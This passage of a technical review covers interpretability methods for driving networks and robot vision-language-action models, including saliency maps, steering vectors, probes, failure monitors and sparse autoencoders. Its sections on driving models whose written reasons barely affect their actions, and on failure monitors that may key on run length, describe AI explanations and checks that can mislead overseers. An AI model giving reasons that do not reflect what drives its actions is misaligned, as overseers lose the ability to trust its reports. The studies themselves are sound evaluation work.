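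"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether saliency maps for image classifiers change when the network's weights are randomized. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their gradients. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, hardly changed. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input fell in between, because the object's outline stayed visible even after much of the network was randomized.

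PilotNet's method was not among those tested, but its formula shows that randomising the three fully connected layers would destroy the network's ability to steer and leave the map unchanged.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. This is a particular problem for driving, because the edges in a road scene are lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars, which are what a person expects a good driver to watch. The better evidence in PilotNet's maps is that one ignored the nearly horizontal line of a crosswalk, which an edge detector would have marked along with the lane lines.

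*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. Road scenes suit this kind of test. One could train a second network on the same video to predict something other than steering, such as whether a traffic light is red, and check whether the two networks' maps differ.

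### The brake light on the dashboard

A map can accurately show what a network relies on and still not alert readers to a problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to brake by imitating a human driver, from images that include the dashboard. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

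This mistake adds little error on recorded data. If a driver brakes for 3 seconds and the camera takes 20 frames a second, the light is off only in the first of the 60 frames, so a network that copies the light is right in the other 59. On the road the network controls the brake itself, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

The dashboard is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted held-out demonstrations better and played worse. They also reproduce driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game GTA V, which compare imitation with and without a record of the car's recent positions:

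| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Would a saliency map reveal the error? For a dashboard light it might, since the light occupies its own patch of the image. But a gradient map can miss even that. Let the light $\ell$ be 0 or 1 and the braking command be

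$$b = \sigma\big(20(\ell - 0.5)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Switching the light off changes $b$ from almost 1 to almost 0. With the light fully on, however, the curve is flat and the gradient is only 0.0009. A road edge with a steady but trivial influence of 0.01 would look eleven times as bright.

PilotNet's method has the opposite weakness, because it could highlight a small bright lamp in any network whose convolutional layers respond to the lamp, whether or not the network's braking depends on it. Kim and Canny's masking would do better, because blacking out the lamp changes the output if the braking depends on it. Someone would still have to notice that the network shouldn't rely on the lamp.

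Misleading cues from driving history are harder to detect with a saliency map because they don't occupy a separate part of the image. Two successive frames show where the lane lines are, and the lines' movement between frames shows how the driver has just steered. A network that follows the road and a network that repeats the last steering command could both produce a map with bright lane lines. A map of where the network looks can't distinguish them, because they use different information from the same pixels.

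As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose intervening on the policy's inputs. They train one policy that works with any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. In two simple control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of episodes. With images, a second network must first split them into separate factors, and the researchers tested the method only in artificial settings. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses recordings of human gaze to shape what the network learns. This may well improve the driving, but after such training, a heat map that resembles human gaze is no longer independent evidence that the network attends to the right things.

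The PilotNet shift test and Kim and Canny's masking both used recorded images instead of letting the network drive. A network that had made the brake-light mistake would look competent on such images.

### Nineteen neurons and a real car

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues put their networks in control of a car. Their design, loosely inspired by the nervous system of a small worm, has 19 control neurons and 253 connections, about a quarter of the 950 needed to connect each neuron to all the others and to the 32 inputs. An LSTM did best on recorded data but failed to drive properly under disturbances. The GTA V results showed the same gap between prediction and driving.

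In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said that the small 19-neuron network concentrates on the kerb and the horizon, and that his group can identify the role of every cell. But the network's 32 inputs come from ordinary convolutional layers, so the part people can inspect begins after those layers have processed the image. PilotNet's method would compute a heat map entirely from the convolutional layers, and the 19 neurons could affect it only by influencing how those layers were trained.

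Lechner and colleagues also studied how the saliency maps change as they add noise to the camera image, using the structural similarity index. For two maps $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical maps score 1. A stable map is welcome if it is also correct, but a method that painted the same strip across the horizon in every frame would score 1 at any noise level. The index is therefore informative only together with the driving results, such as the number of crashes at each noise level.

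Small networks can also be described neuron by neuron. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) relates single neurons in lane-following networks to the car's heading error and its distance from the lane centre. One neuron gave finer control when the car was to the right of the centre. A heat map could mark the lane line but not show which of these quantities the network takes from it. The evaluation used 100 drives of about 10 seconds each in VISTA, a simulator built from real driving data.

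Hidden states do not always add information about when a driving model will fail. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained monitors to predict from hidden states when two driving models, one that maps lanes and one that plans a path, were about to fail. Across 61,432 samples, simpler monitors that used only the car's state and the models' outputs did better, and adding the hidden states to them gave no statistically clear gain.

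### Written reasons

Researchers still use heat maps. *Neuronal Stochastic Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning* (2026), for example, presents Grad-CAM maps alongside laps in the CarRacing simulator. However, many recent driving models are VLAs that write a reason before they output a path, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk". This text is easier to read than a heat map, but it too may not show what the model relies on, because the movement may not depend on the words. The same doubt applies to robots that navigate by camera from written instructions.

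Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving VLAs by editing the models' own reasoning while the images stayed the same. Some edits reversed the decision, some substituted a decision from another scene, and others replaced the text with dots or deleted it. Any change of wording might nudge the path a little, so for the edits that changed the meaning they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

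$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two paths, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path after the model's unedited reasoning, and $a_T$ is the path after edit $T$. Across models and benchmarks, changing the meaning of the reasoning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras.

Comparing a text edit with blanking the cameras can make the edit's effect look too small. Suppose blanking the cameras moves the path by 5 metres, and the edited sentence changes a half-metre nudge to the left into one to the right. Even if the model followed the text perfectly, the edit would move the path by at most 1 metre, a fifth as far as blanking the cameras does. It would be fairer to measure whether the path moves in the direction the edited sentence describes.

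In the second experiment, Manalu and colleagues took the object that a model had named as its reason, erased it and its shadow from the camera frames with an image-editing model, and had the VLA write new reasoning and plan a new path. They did this for 157, 164 and 104 objects in three of the four models, respectively. Unlike a black patch, an erased car leaves a plausible road behind, and the researchers discarded scenes with visible traces of the edit. They conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. All of these tests used recorded scenes, so they measure the planned path and not what the car would do next.

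Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without different inputs. The models still planned well without written reasoning, and even without images, but they planned worse without the text that supplies prior information. A model that plans well without images can also plan well when its explanation of the scene is wrong.

One response is to train the two to agree. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a driving model when its own reasoning $z$ makes it more confident in its own path $\hat a$, given the observation $o$. In the usual notation, the reward has the form

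$$\log \pi(\hat a \mid o, z) - \log \pi(\hat a \mid o)$$

A second reward compares the model's reasoning with text that implies a different manoeuvre. Both rewards make the path depend more on the text, but they do not ensure that the text is true. A model that writes "the road is clear" and drives on is consistent even when the road is blocked. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls for causal intervention tests and for evaluation of whether the reasoning affects closed-loop behaviour. Recorded scenes cannot provide that closed-loop evaluation.

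### Pushing a forecast

Tas and Wagner's *Words in Motion* (2024) goes beyond maps and text and edits the hidden state of transformers that forecast how road users will move. They sorted motion into classes, such as low and high speed, and found that the hidden states for each class gather closely around their own average. A standard measure of this compares the spread of two classes with the distance between their averages:

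$$V = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}$$

Values near zero mean tight, well-separated groups. Adding a control vector, a concept direction fitted to two opposing classes, changed the forecast. Refining the vectors with a sparse autoencoder made the effect more linear. The vectors also helped the models handle data with different characteristics from the training data.

Finding speed in the hidden state is unsurprising because a road user's past track already contains it. The change in the forecast is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention. Tas and Wagner acknowledge that they assumed a flat space, where adding vectors makes sense, and that their analysis of how the classes separate relied on probes and the measure above. A forecast never changes the forecaster's next input, so these experiments avoid the feedback that complicates the same kind of intervention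 in a VLA that moves a robot arm.

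## Can concepts such as "fast" or "up" be found and pushed inside a vision-language-action model?

The control vectors that steered motion forecasts came from examples of slow and fast motion. VLAs are built from language models, so many of their internal vectors are in the same space as the vectors for words. A researcher can look for "fast" by finding the internal vectors that raise the model's score for the word "fast", without collecting any robot data.

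### Reading words off the weights

A feed-forward layer's output, as described earlier, is a sum of fixed vectors $w_i$ weighted by activations $f_i(x)$ that depend on the input. To label each of these value vectors, Häon and colleagues apply the conversion by which the model turns its final activations into word scores:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{out}}\, w_i)$$

Here $W_{\text{out}}$ is the unembedding matrix, and the vector is labelled with the most likely words under $p_i$. In π0, one vector in layer 15 gives high probability to "tough", "strength" and "toughest", and one in layer 18 gives high probability to Spanish given names.

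To find out whether robot training had erased such labels, Häon and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers of π0, and ten from each layer of PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built on. They counted a vector as having a pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens had something in common. Patterns were similarly common in the two models. They estimated that training rewired under 25% of neurons for action.

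Häon and colleagues also counted the action tokens among each vector's top 100. Action tokens made up at least a few percent in every layer and were most common in the last. In OpenVLA, 256 of the 32,000 vocabulary entries are action tokens, so a random list of 100 would contain fewer than one on average. The researchers conclude that the models refine their actions from the first layers onwards, with no abrupt switch from processing the task to computing control. This inference is weak for early layers, because the projection shows which tokens a vector would favour if no calculations followed it, and dozens follow a vector in layer 1.

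Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning on DROID, a large set of demonstrations with a real robot arm. Nearly all the tokens whose frequency changed most were action tokens. Common words from the DROID instructions also became about 1.2 times as frequent.

### Clamping "fast", "slow" and "up"

To steer, Häon and colleagues collect a set $S$ of value vectors whose top words share a meaning. They pick the set by hand or by clustering the vectors according to the average embedding of their top words. They then hold the activations of that set at a constant $\alpha$, which shifts the layer's output by

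$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, w_i$$

Clamping neurons to $\alpha$ differs from adding a fixed vector. A neuron already at $\alpha$ contributes nothing to the shift, and the clamp removes any information a neuron's activation carried about the current scene.

Häon and colleagues tested OpenVLA on ten long tabletop tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. They clamped "fast" or "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 vectors, out of about 352,000, at values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 20, and ran each task ten times per setting. On average, the hand moved 27.73% further with "fast" clusters than with "slow" ones, and in one setting it moved 148.54% further. The difference was statistically significant in all ten matched comparisons (p < 0.001).

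The effect sizes (the difference divided by the spread of the data) ranged from −0.09 to 1.42. If the sign follows "fast" minus "slow", the "fast" cluster moved the arm slightly less in at least one setting. An effect of 0.09 is also surprisingly significant for 100 runs per side. It could reach p < 0.001 if the matched runs were nearly identical, or if the test counted single time steps, which are not independent. Because the comparison is between "fast" and "slow", it doesn't show whether one cluster sped the arm up or the other slowed it down.

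With "up" clusters drawn from the late half of the model, the hand's average displacement was 0.086, close to the 0.098 for clusters drawn from all layers. Clusters from the early half produced only 0.007. This fits the idea that explicit motion concepts are concentrated near the output, but the selection method favours the same result, because reading a vector through the output vocabulary works best in late layers. An early layer might represent "up" in a form that this method cannot label. Häon and colleagues also measured displacement along an axis they call Y, whereas Buurmeijer and colleagues use z for the vertical in the same simulator. If the two papers label the axes alike, the "up" test measured sideways movement.

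These simulated results measure distance moved, not task completion. Babu and colleagues later applied fixed clamping to a fine-tuned OpenVLA and also recorded task success. The unsteered policy succeeded in 71.37% of runs, and strong clamping cut this to as little as 1.8%. In their example, an arm steered upwards hit the top of a microwave while trying to put a mug inside. They then adjusted the strength of the push during the run, which kept success close to the unsteered rate.

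### "Low" and "slow" on a real arm

Häon and colleagues also tested π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. The two tasks were carrying a toy penguin to a basket and carrying a toy seal to a plate. For each concept, they clamped six value vectors at 10 and compared the result with three baselines: leaving the model unmodified, adding the concept word to the instruction, and clamping six randomly chosen vectors at the same value.

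Steering with the "low" cluster produced the lowest paths, and steering with the "slow" cluster produced the slowest movement. With the "high" and "fast" clusters, the robot moved much as it did under the unmodified model. Random vectors changed little, and changing the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have treated its usual path as high and fast. That would mean it had mostly learned the high runs, which made up only a third of its training data for the penguin task.

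The robot results support only a limited conclusion because the training data already contained the variations being steered. Häon and colleagues deliberately recorded 75 penguin runs, 25 each at low, medium and high heights, and 120 seal runs at three speeds. They did not label the runs by height or speed, so the link between the word "low" and a low path had to come from the model's earlier training. The experiment therefore shows that a word can select among behaviours the robot was trained on, but it did not test behaviours absent from the data.

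In the speed test, Häon and colleagues computed the action under every condition at each step, executed only the unsteered one, and compared the sizes of the predicted movements. All conditions therefore saw identical images, which makes the comparison clean, but no steered action ever affected the next input. In the height test, the steered policy controlled the arm, for ten runs per condition.

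The clusters were also less pure than their names suggest. The "slow" cluster came from a search for "slow" and "safe", and the "fast" cluster from a search for "fast" and "risk". One of the six "low" vectors has "low" and "high" alternating at the top of its word list, so it may represent height in general, in which case we can't tell from its name which way it will push.

### The smallest change that reaches a target

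Buurmeijer and colleagues learn a direction from labelled robot data instead of relying on words. Their *observer* is a linear probe with weights $W$ and offset $b$. It takes $x$, the average of a layer's activations over all tokens, and computes an estimate $\hat\xi$ of some property, such as the hand's height or the kind of grasp. They fitted observers to OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on recorded data and report the best layer for each quantity. The hand's position was easy to read, with $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00, and its orientation was somewhat harder (0.53 to 0.99). Probes for the upcoming action scored well below those for position. On real-robot data the action scores were about a third lower than in simulation, while the position scores hardly changed.

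The high position scores mean different things in different models. π0.5 receives the joint readings as text tokens, so a probe on those layers partly recovers an input. OpenVLA gets only a camera image, so its score of at least 0.81 must come from that image. The ranking of models is less clear. In the abstract on the ICML conference site, Buurmeijer and colleagues describe action-related features as poorly linearly separable in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable in π0.5. Their revised paper drops this contrast and reports linearly readable information in both kinds of model. They tested OpenVLA on a different dataset from the others, so a difference in scores could come from the data.

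An observer also gives the smallest push that would move its reading into a chosen range. If the reading $\hat\xi$ is above the upper limit $\xi_{\max}$, the controller adds

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\|W\|^2}$$

A matching formula applies to readings below the lower limit, and the push is zero inside the range. With $W = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (1, 1)$, the reading is 7. To bring it down to 2, the controller adds $u = -5\,(3,4)/25 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, which gives $(0.4, 0.2)$ and a reading of 2. Any component of $u$ at right angles to $W$ would make the push longer without changing the reading. The controller adds the same $u$ to every token because that is the smallest total change that shifts the average by $u$.

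A fixed push moves every reading by the same amount, so some readings overshoot while others fall short. This controller instead places each reading at the edge of the range. The guarantee covers only the reading, and the robot may not follow it. Buurmeijer and colleagues first checked single outputs of π0 and π0-FAST to see whether the commands follow the reading. As they pushed harder along $W$, the commanded movement changed in graded steps in all six directions of motion, while the gripper command changed less regularly.

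They then let a steered π0.5 control the arm. In simulation, the arm had to carry an object while keeping the lift below 10 cm or above 20 cm. The controller greatly increased how often the arm met either limit, and task success stayed high. Adding words to the instruction had no meaningful effect. Value-vector steering met the upper limit in about 74% of runs and the lower limit in none. Häon and colleagues saw the same asymmetry on the UR5, where "low" worked and "high" did not. Clipping the commanded motion at the limit, a far simpler method, also did well. It needs no access to the network, but it does need a 4 cm safety margin for the lower bound.

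### Which grasp, which object

Clipping cannot make a robot pick up a mug by its handle, because a handle grasp cannot be defined as a limit on a single movement. For properties like this, Buurmeijer and colleagues labelled whole runs by outcome and trained the observer to predict that outcome from activations. Only the wine bottle task was simulated. The table gives the share of runs with the preferred outcome.

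| Preferred outcome | Unmodified π0.5 | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle held by its base (100 runs) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Coffee mug held by its handle (50 runs) | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not metal fork, for a blender (50 runs) | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven (50 runs) | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

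These results are stronger than the height results because the push changed which action the robot carried out, not just the size of a movement. The observers also needed little data. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted them on the 50 unmodified runs, and in the mug task only seven of those (14%) ended in a handle grasp.

With no errors in fifty runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, and Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that the method does not guarantee safety. For the bowls, the fork and the banana, a run counted as a success if the robot handled the chosen object, so the figures don't measure whether it loaded the blender or the oven. The drop from 52% to 40% when the blender instruction was reworded could be due to chance, because the samples are small.

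Another possibility is that the observer's direction represents reaching to one side of the table rather than "banana". If the banana usually lay on that side in the 50 runs, such a direction would predict the choice equally well. Grant and colleagues raise this objection to all single-direction edits, because objects and their usual places are correlated in the training data. Swapping the two objects after fitting the observer, then steering again, would distinguish the two explanations.

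### Does the model anticipate what its actions will do?

The probes so far read the present state, the next action or the eventual outcome of a run. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for something more ambitious, a *world model*, meaning knowledge of how the scene will change. They averaged OpenVLA's input embeddings over the image into one vector $e_t$ per step and trained probes on the activations of a middle or late layer to predict the change

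$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t$$

They predicted the change from $e_t$ to $e_{t+1}$ because the scene hardly alters between steps, so a probe for $e_{t+1}$ itself would score well by repeating $e_t$. They used 400 LIBERO episodes with almost 67,000 steps, and trained probes on $e_t$ alone as a baseline.

Across four groups of tasks, the best probes scored an $R^2$ of 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead. They beat the baseline in every group and at every distance. Layers 7, 15 and 22 gave the best probes, and layer 30 was less useful. An early checkpoint of OpenVLA showed little of the effect. Linear probes did at least as well as small neural networks, although 400 episodes may be too few to train the networks.

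Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an implicit world model. But the activations have two advantages over the averaged-image baseline besides any world model. OpenVLA is about to output an action, so a probe that can read that action from the activations can predict where the arm will be without any knowledge of physics. The activations also carry the instruction, from which the probe can infer where the arm will probably be in thirty steps. A baseline given the image, the instruction and the model's chosen action would be a much stricter test. The best probes at ten and thirty steps also received the embeddings as well as the activations, so those scores don't measure the activations alone.

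Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set a standard that would rule out the first explanation. On their definition, a representation should predict the outcome of any candidate action, including ones the model would not choose. Suppose a hand is at height $h$ and a candidate plan moves it vertically at speed $u(t)$ for a time $H$. Its final height is

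$$h + \int_0^H u\,dt = (h,\ 1) \cdot \Big(1,\ \int_0^H u\,dt\Big)$$

The first vector depends only on the state and the second only on the plan. This is still a linear probe, but its weights change with the plan. Jeong and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, a single representation of this kind can be used to approximate several quantities at once, to any desired accuracy. The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such a representation. In their tests on OpenVLA-OFT, linear probes and linear steering remained competitive with much more flexible nonlinear methods.

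The same theory explains why one fixed push may fail. If a link of length $L$ holds the hand at height $L \sin\theta$, turning the joint by a small angle $\delta$ changes the height by about $L\,\delta\cos\theta$. The turn lifts the hand when the link is level, does almost nothing when it is upright, and lowers the hand past upright, so in the theory the steering direction depends on the state. This problem applies to the UR5 model, which outputs joint positions, unless its later layers translate "low" into the right joint angles for each pose. OpenVLA outputs displacements of the hand, for which "up" is the same direction everywhere.

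### Directions for success and failure

Some researchers look for a more general concept inside VLAs, whether the task is going well. The failure detector in *SAFE* (2025) reads the hidden state $e_t$ of the last layer before the model decodes its action. In one version, a small network $g$ scores each step and the detector adds up the scores:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

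Another version uses an LSTM. Both are trained only on whether each run succeeded, not on when it went wrong. Plots of π0-FAST's hidden states motivated the design. In those plots, failed runs of different tasks ended up in the same region, the "failure zone", and one run entered it after the robot dropped a pot.

Detectors are scored by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so chance is 0.5. On tasks not used in training, the summing version of SAFE averaged 0.78 across OpenVLA, π0-FAST and two π0 set-ups. The best simple distance measure on the same hidden states reached 0.74, and measures of the model's uncertainty about its tokens scored 0.54 to 0.62. Measuring how much ten sampled actions disagree did slightly better than SAFE for π0 on LIBERO, but it slows the robot, while SAFE adds under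 a millisecond. The hidden states thus helped here, unlike in the driving study described earlier, where simpler monitors did as well without them.

Part of the detector's reported performance might come from run length. If successful runs stop when the task is done and failed ones continue to the time limit, the summed score is larger for failures even when every step gets the same score. A detector that output 0.5 at each step would reach 100 after 200 steps and 250 after 500. The comparison doesn't include elapsed time as a baseline. The LSTM version doesn't sum its scores and averaged 0.77, which suggests that run length is not the whole explanation, although an LSTM can learn to count steps.

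SAFE sets its alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a method that uses past successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms. The limit holds if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, which is doubtful here because SAFE sets it on familiar tasks and applies it to new ones. On a real arm with 13 tasks, the alarms in the published examples came after the policy froze or an object slipped from the gripper. In such cases the detector may be detecting a visible failure rather than an internal sign that one is coming. In some simulated tests, though, its alarms came early in the run, possibly before a human judge would have seen the failure.

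Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, push the model towards activity typical of success. They record one layer in successful and failed runs and build a filter, called a conceptor, for each group:

$$C = R\,(R + s^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

$R$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $s$ sets how selective the filter is. A direction with variance $\lambda$ passes with strength $\lambda/(\lambda + s^{-2})$, so strongly varying directions survive and weak ones shrink. Miao and colleagues combine the filters to keep what is present in success and absent in failure. For a direction that the success filter passes with strength $a$ and the failure filter with strength $c$, the combined strength is

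$$\frac{a\,(1-c)}{a + (1-c) - a\,(1-c)}$$

Take $s = 1$. A direction with variance 9 in successes and 1/9 in failures has $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, and gets a strength of 0.82. One with variance 9 in both gets 0.10, and so does one with variance 1/9 in both. The robot then runs with each activation $h$ replaced by a blend,

$$h' = (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}}\, h$$

where $C_{\text{steer}}$ is the combined filter. At $\beta = 0.2$, the first direction keeps 96% of its size and the other two keep 82%.

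This gate can only shrink activity. Miao and colleagues regard the directions that success and failure share as irrelevant to the outcome, but the hand's position also varies in both kinds of run, and the policy always needs it. A small $\beta$ limits the damage. Shrinking random directions by the same amounts would show how much the choice of directions matters.

Miao and colleagues fitted the gate for each task on 15 runs and tested it on 30 new ones, for π0.5, π0-FAST, GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy, a robot controller without a language model. Average success rose by over 20 percentage points in simulation and over 40 on a real arm, where each of the three tasks had 15 trials. The gate also did better than adding a single direction, steering with SAE features, or fine-tuning on the same 15 runs. On two of the three simulated benchmarks, they used early checkpoints because the fully trained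 models rarely failed. The gains on those two benchmarks show that a partly trained policy can do better without changes to its weights, but they may not carry over to a fully trained one.

Miao and colleagues found that failures share structure across tasks, while successes are mostly specific to each task. Together with SAFE's failure zone, this suggests that failures have a common signature in the activations. But a robot that has failed often sits still with an empty gripper, whatever the task, so the signature may only reflect similar camera images. Comparing the activations of failing and succeeding runs before they visibly diverge would show whether the signature is already present then.

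Steering also rescued failing runs in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), which covers robots that navigate by camera from written instructions. In simulation, pushing along the difference between two groups' average activations had the intended effect in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting, against about 3% for random vectors. In real buildings, the experimenters ran the unmodified policy first and applied the push when an operator judged that it had failed. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, which fits 16 and then 32 of 43 trials. Because the push came with a second chance, the unsteered policy would need the same second chance to show how many of the 16 rescues came from the push.

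### Rewording the instruction instead

The easiest way to change a VLA's behaviour is to reword its instruction, but the steering studies tested this only weakly. Häon and colleagues put one or two words in front of the training sentence, as in "low place penguin in basket". All 75 training runs in that task had used the same sentence, so nothing in training taught the model that extra words could change the height of the path. Buurmeijer and colleagues report the better of two wordings for the wine bottle. Even so, rewording raised handle grasps from 14% to 46%, more than value vectors did.

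Searching over wordings works better than writing one by hand. In *RL²-VLA* (2026), the robot draws 40 candidate actions before it moves. Drawing these 40 from eight rewordings of the instruction instead of one raised success for every method tested. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a second model trained to write instructions for a VLA whose weights stay fixed. The rewritten instructions raised success on a real robot, and in most tasks the successful runs also took fewer steps. However, generating the text slowed replanning to 3.6 times a second, whereas the linear controller of Buurmeijer and colleagues adds only about 1% to the model's running time.

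An instruction also has the advantage that a person can read it and see what the robot was told. A fair comparison between instructions and steering should give both the same data. Buurmeijer and colleagues gave their observers 50 labelled runs, so an experimenter could use 50 runs to choose among wordings before testing the best one against the steered model.

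## What do sparse autoencoders find in robot models?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a layer's activations into a long list of features, without requiring the researcher to choose concepts first. The researcher then works out what each feature responds to and whether the robot's movement depends on it. By contrast, Häon and colleagues searched OpenVLA for words they had chosen, such as "fast", and Buurmeijer and colleagues trained their observers on runs they had labelled.

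### Training an SAE on a robot model

The researcher runs the model on recorded or simulated episodes and saves a chosen layer's output vectors. In π0.5, these can come from the vision-language backbone or the action expert. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 of each. For the action expert, they saved only the vectors from the last denoising step.

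Their TopK rule keeps the 100 largest entries for the backbone and 64 for the expert. Jin and colleagues use BatchTopK, a variant that sets the limit for a whole batch, so complicated moments can use more than 64 features and simple ones fewer.

The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the width of the hidden state. OpenVLA's hidden state has a width of 4,096, so a factor of 8 gives 32,768 features, but many of them may be dead, meaning they never activate. In Jin and colleagues' OpenVLA dictionaries, only 3.1% of the features at layer 16 and 8.0% at layer 31 were ever active, or about 1,000 and 2,600. Swann and colleagues chose a factor of 1 for π0.5 because wider dictionaries had far more dead features and were about as easy to interpret as narrower ones.

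The SAE can encode each token separately or the average of all tokens. At each time step, π0.5's backbone processes 768 image tokens and about 21 text tokens. Saving all their activations for 2,000 episodes would take about 3.5 terabytes per layer. Swann and colleagues mostly use one average per time step, and argue that a time step is the natural unit of robot behaviour. One word of the instruction then makes up about 1/789 (0.13%) of the average, so their features should reflect the scene and the stage of the task much more than the wording.

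### Features that recur and features tied to one episode

Swann and colleagues call a feature *general* if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes. They call it *memorised* if it responds to one episode, one scene or a narrow version of a task. To sort thousands of features, they compute four statistics for each:

- $\bar o$, how many times it switches on in an episode, averaged over the episodes where it is active at all
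- $c$, the share of episodes in which it is ever active
- $\bar a$, its average peak activation
- $\bar\ell$, the average length of an active spell, as a fraction of the episode

They labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand and fitted a logistic regression. On LIBERO it gave

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma\big(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar a - 0.36\,\bar\ell\big)$$

In a π0.5 model fine-tuned on LIBERO's 40 tasks, 188 of the 7,175 active features across four backbone layers (2.6%) counted as general under the formula. Swann and colleagues also measured features in a π0.5 model fine-tuned on DROID, using 2,000 DROID episodes that covered 1,545 tasks. Under a second formula, 719 of 6,649 features (10.8%) counted as general. In OpenVLA, on ten LIBERO tasks, only 42 of 9,389 were general.

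A memorised feature can still be easy to interpret. In a random sample of 120 features, Swann and colleagues matched 95 to an identifiable event or visual state. One DROID feature responds most strongly to grasping chess pieces in a particular office and more weakly to chess boards elsewhere.

The formula is less reliable than its perfect accuracy on the 30 labelled features suggests, because Swann and colleagues left ambiguous features out of the labelled set. It also depends heavily on how often a feature switches on. A feature that switches on once in every episode, as a signal for "task finished" might, scores −0.51 before the last two terms and needs a high peak to count as general. A feature that switches on in only 1% of episodes, but three times in each of them, gets a probability of about 0.8 of being general. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that features active only at the start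 or end of every episode fit their categories badly.

The formula for estimating the probability that a feature is general also differs between the two datasets. A feature that switches on 1.5 times per episode in half of the episodes, with an average peak of 0.5 and each activation lasting a tenth of the episode, has a probability of 0.44 under the LIBERO formula and 0.64 under the DROID one. Some of the gap between 2.6% and 10.8% may therefore come from the formulas. The OpenVLA result is weak evidence about the effect of dataset size because it comes from a different model as well as a smaller dataset.

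Swann and colleagues also studied how the mix of features changes during fine-tuning. *Knowledge insulation* is a training method that stops the action expert's errors from adjusting the vision-language backbone's weights and trains the backbone to predict action tokens instead. On DROID, without insulation, the median probability that a feature was general was 0.190 after 10,000 training steps, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000. With insulation it was 0.206. Features also appeared in fewer episodes as ordinary fine-tuning went on, and insulation reversed this trend.

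The medians changed little after the first 30,000 steps and stayed far below 0.5 with either method. Swann and colleagues call the shifts subtle and say the idea needs a more rigorous evaluation. The released LIBERO and DROID models both used knowledge insulation, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

### Steering one feature

Swann and colleagues steered the policy by adding a multiple of one feature's direction to every token from the tenth time step onwards. They chose two features from layer 5 of the LIBERO model's backbone. F128 is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. When they steered with F128, the simulated arm moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. F1902 is normally active while the robot carries an object, and its activation increases as the hand nears the goal. When they steered with F1902, the arm skipped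 the grasp and went straight to the goal, and in one run it pushed the basket aside.

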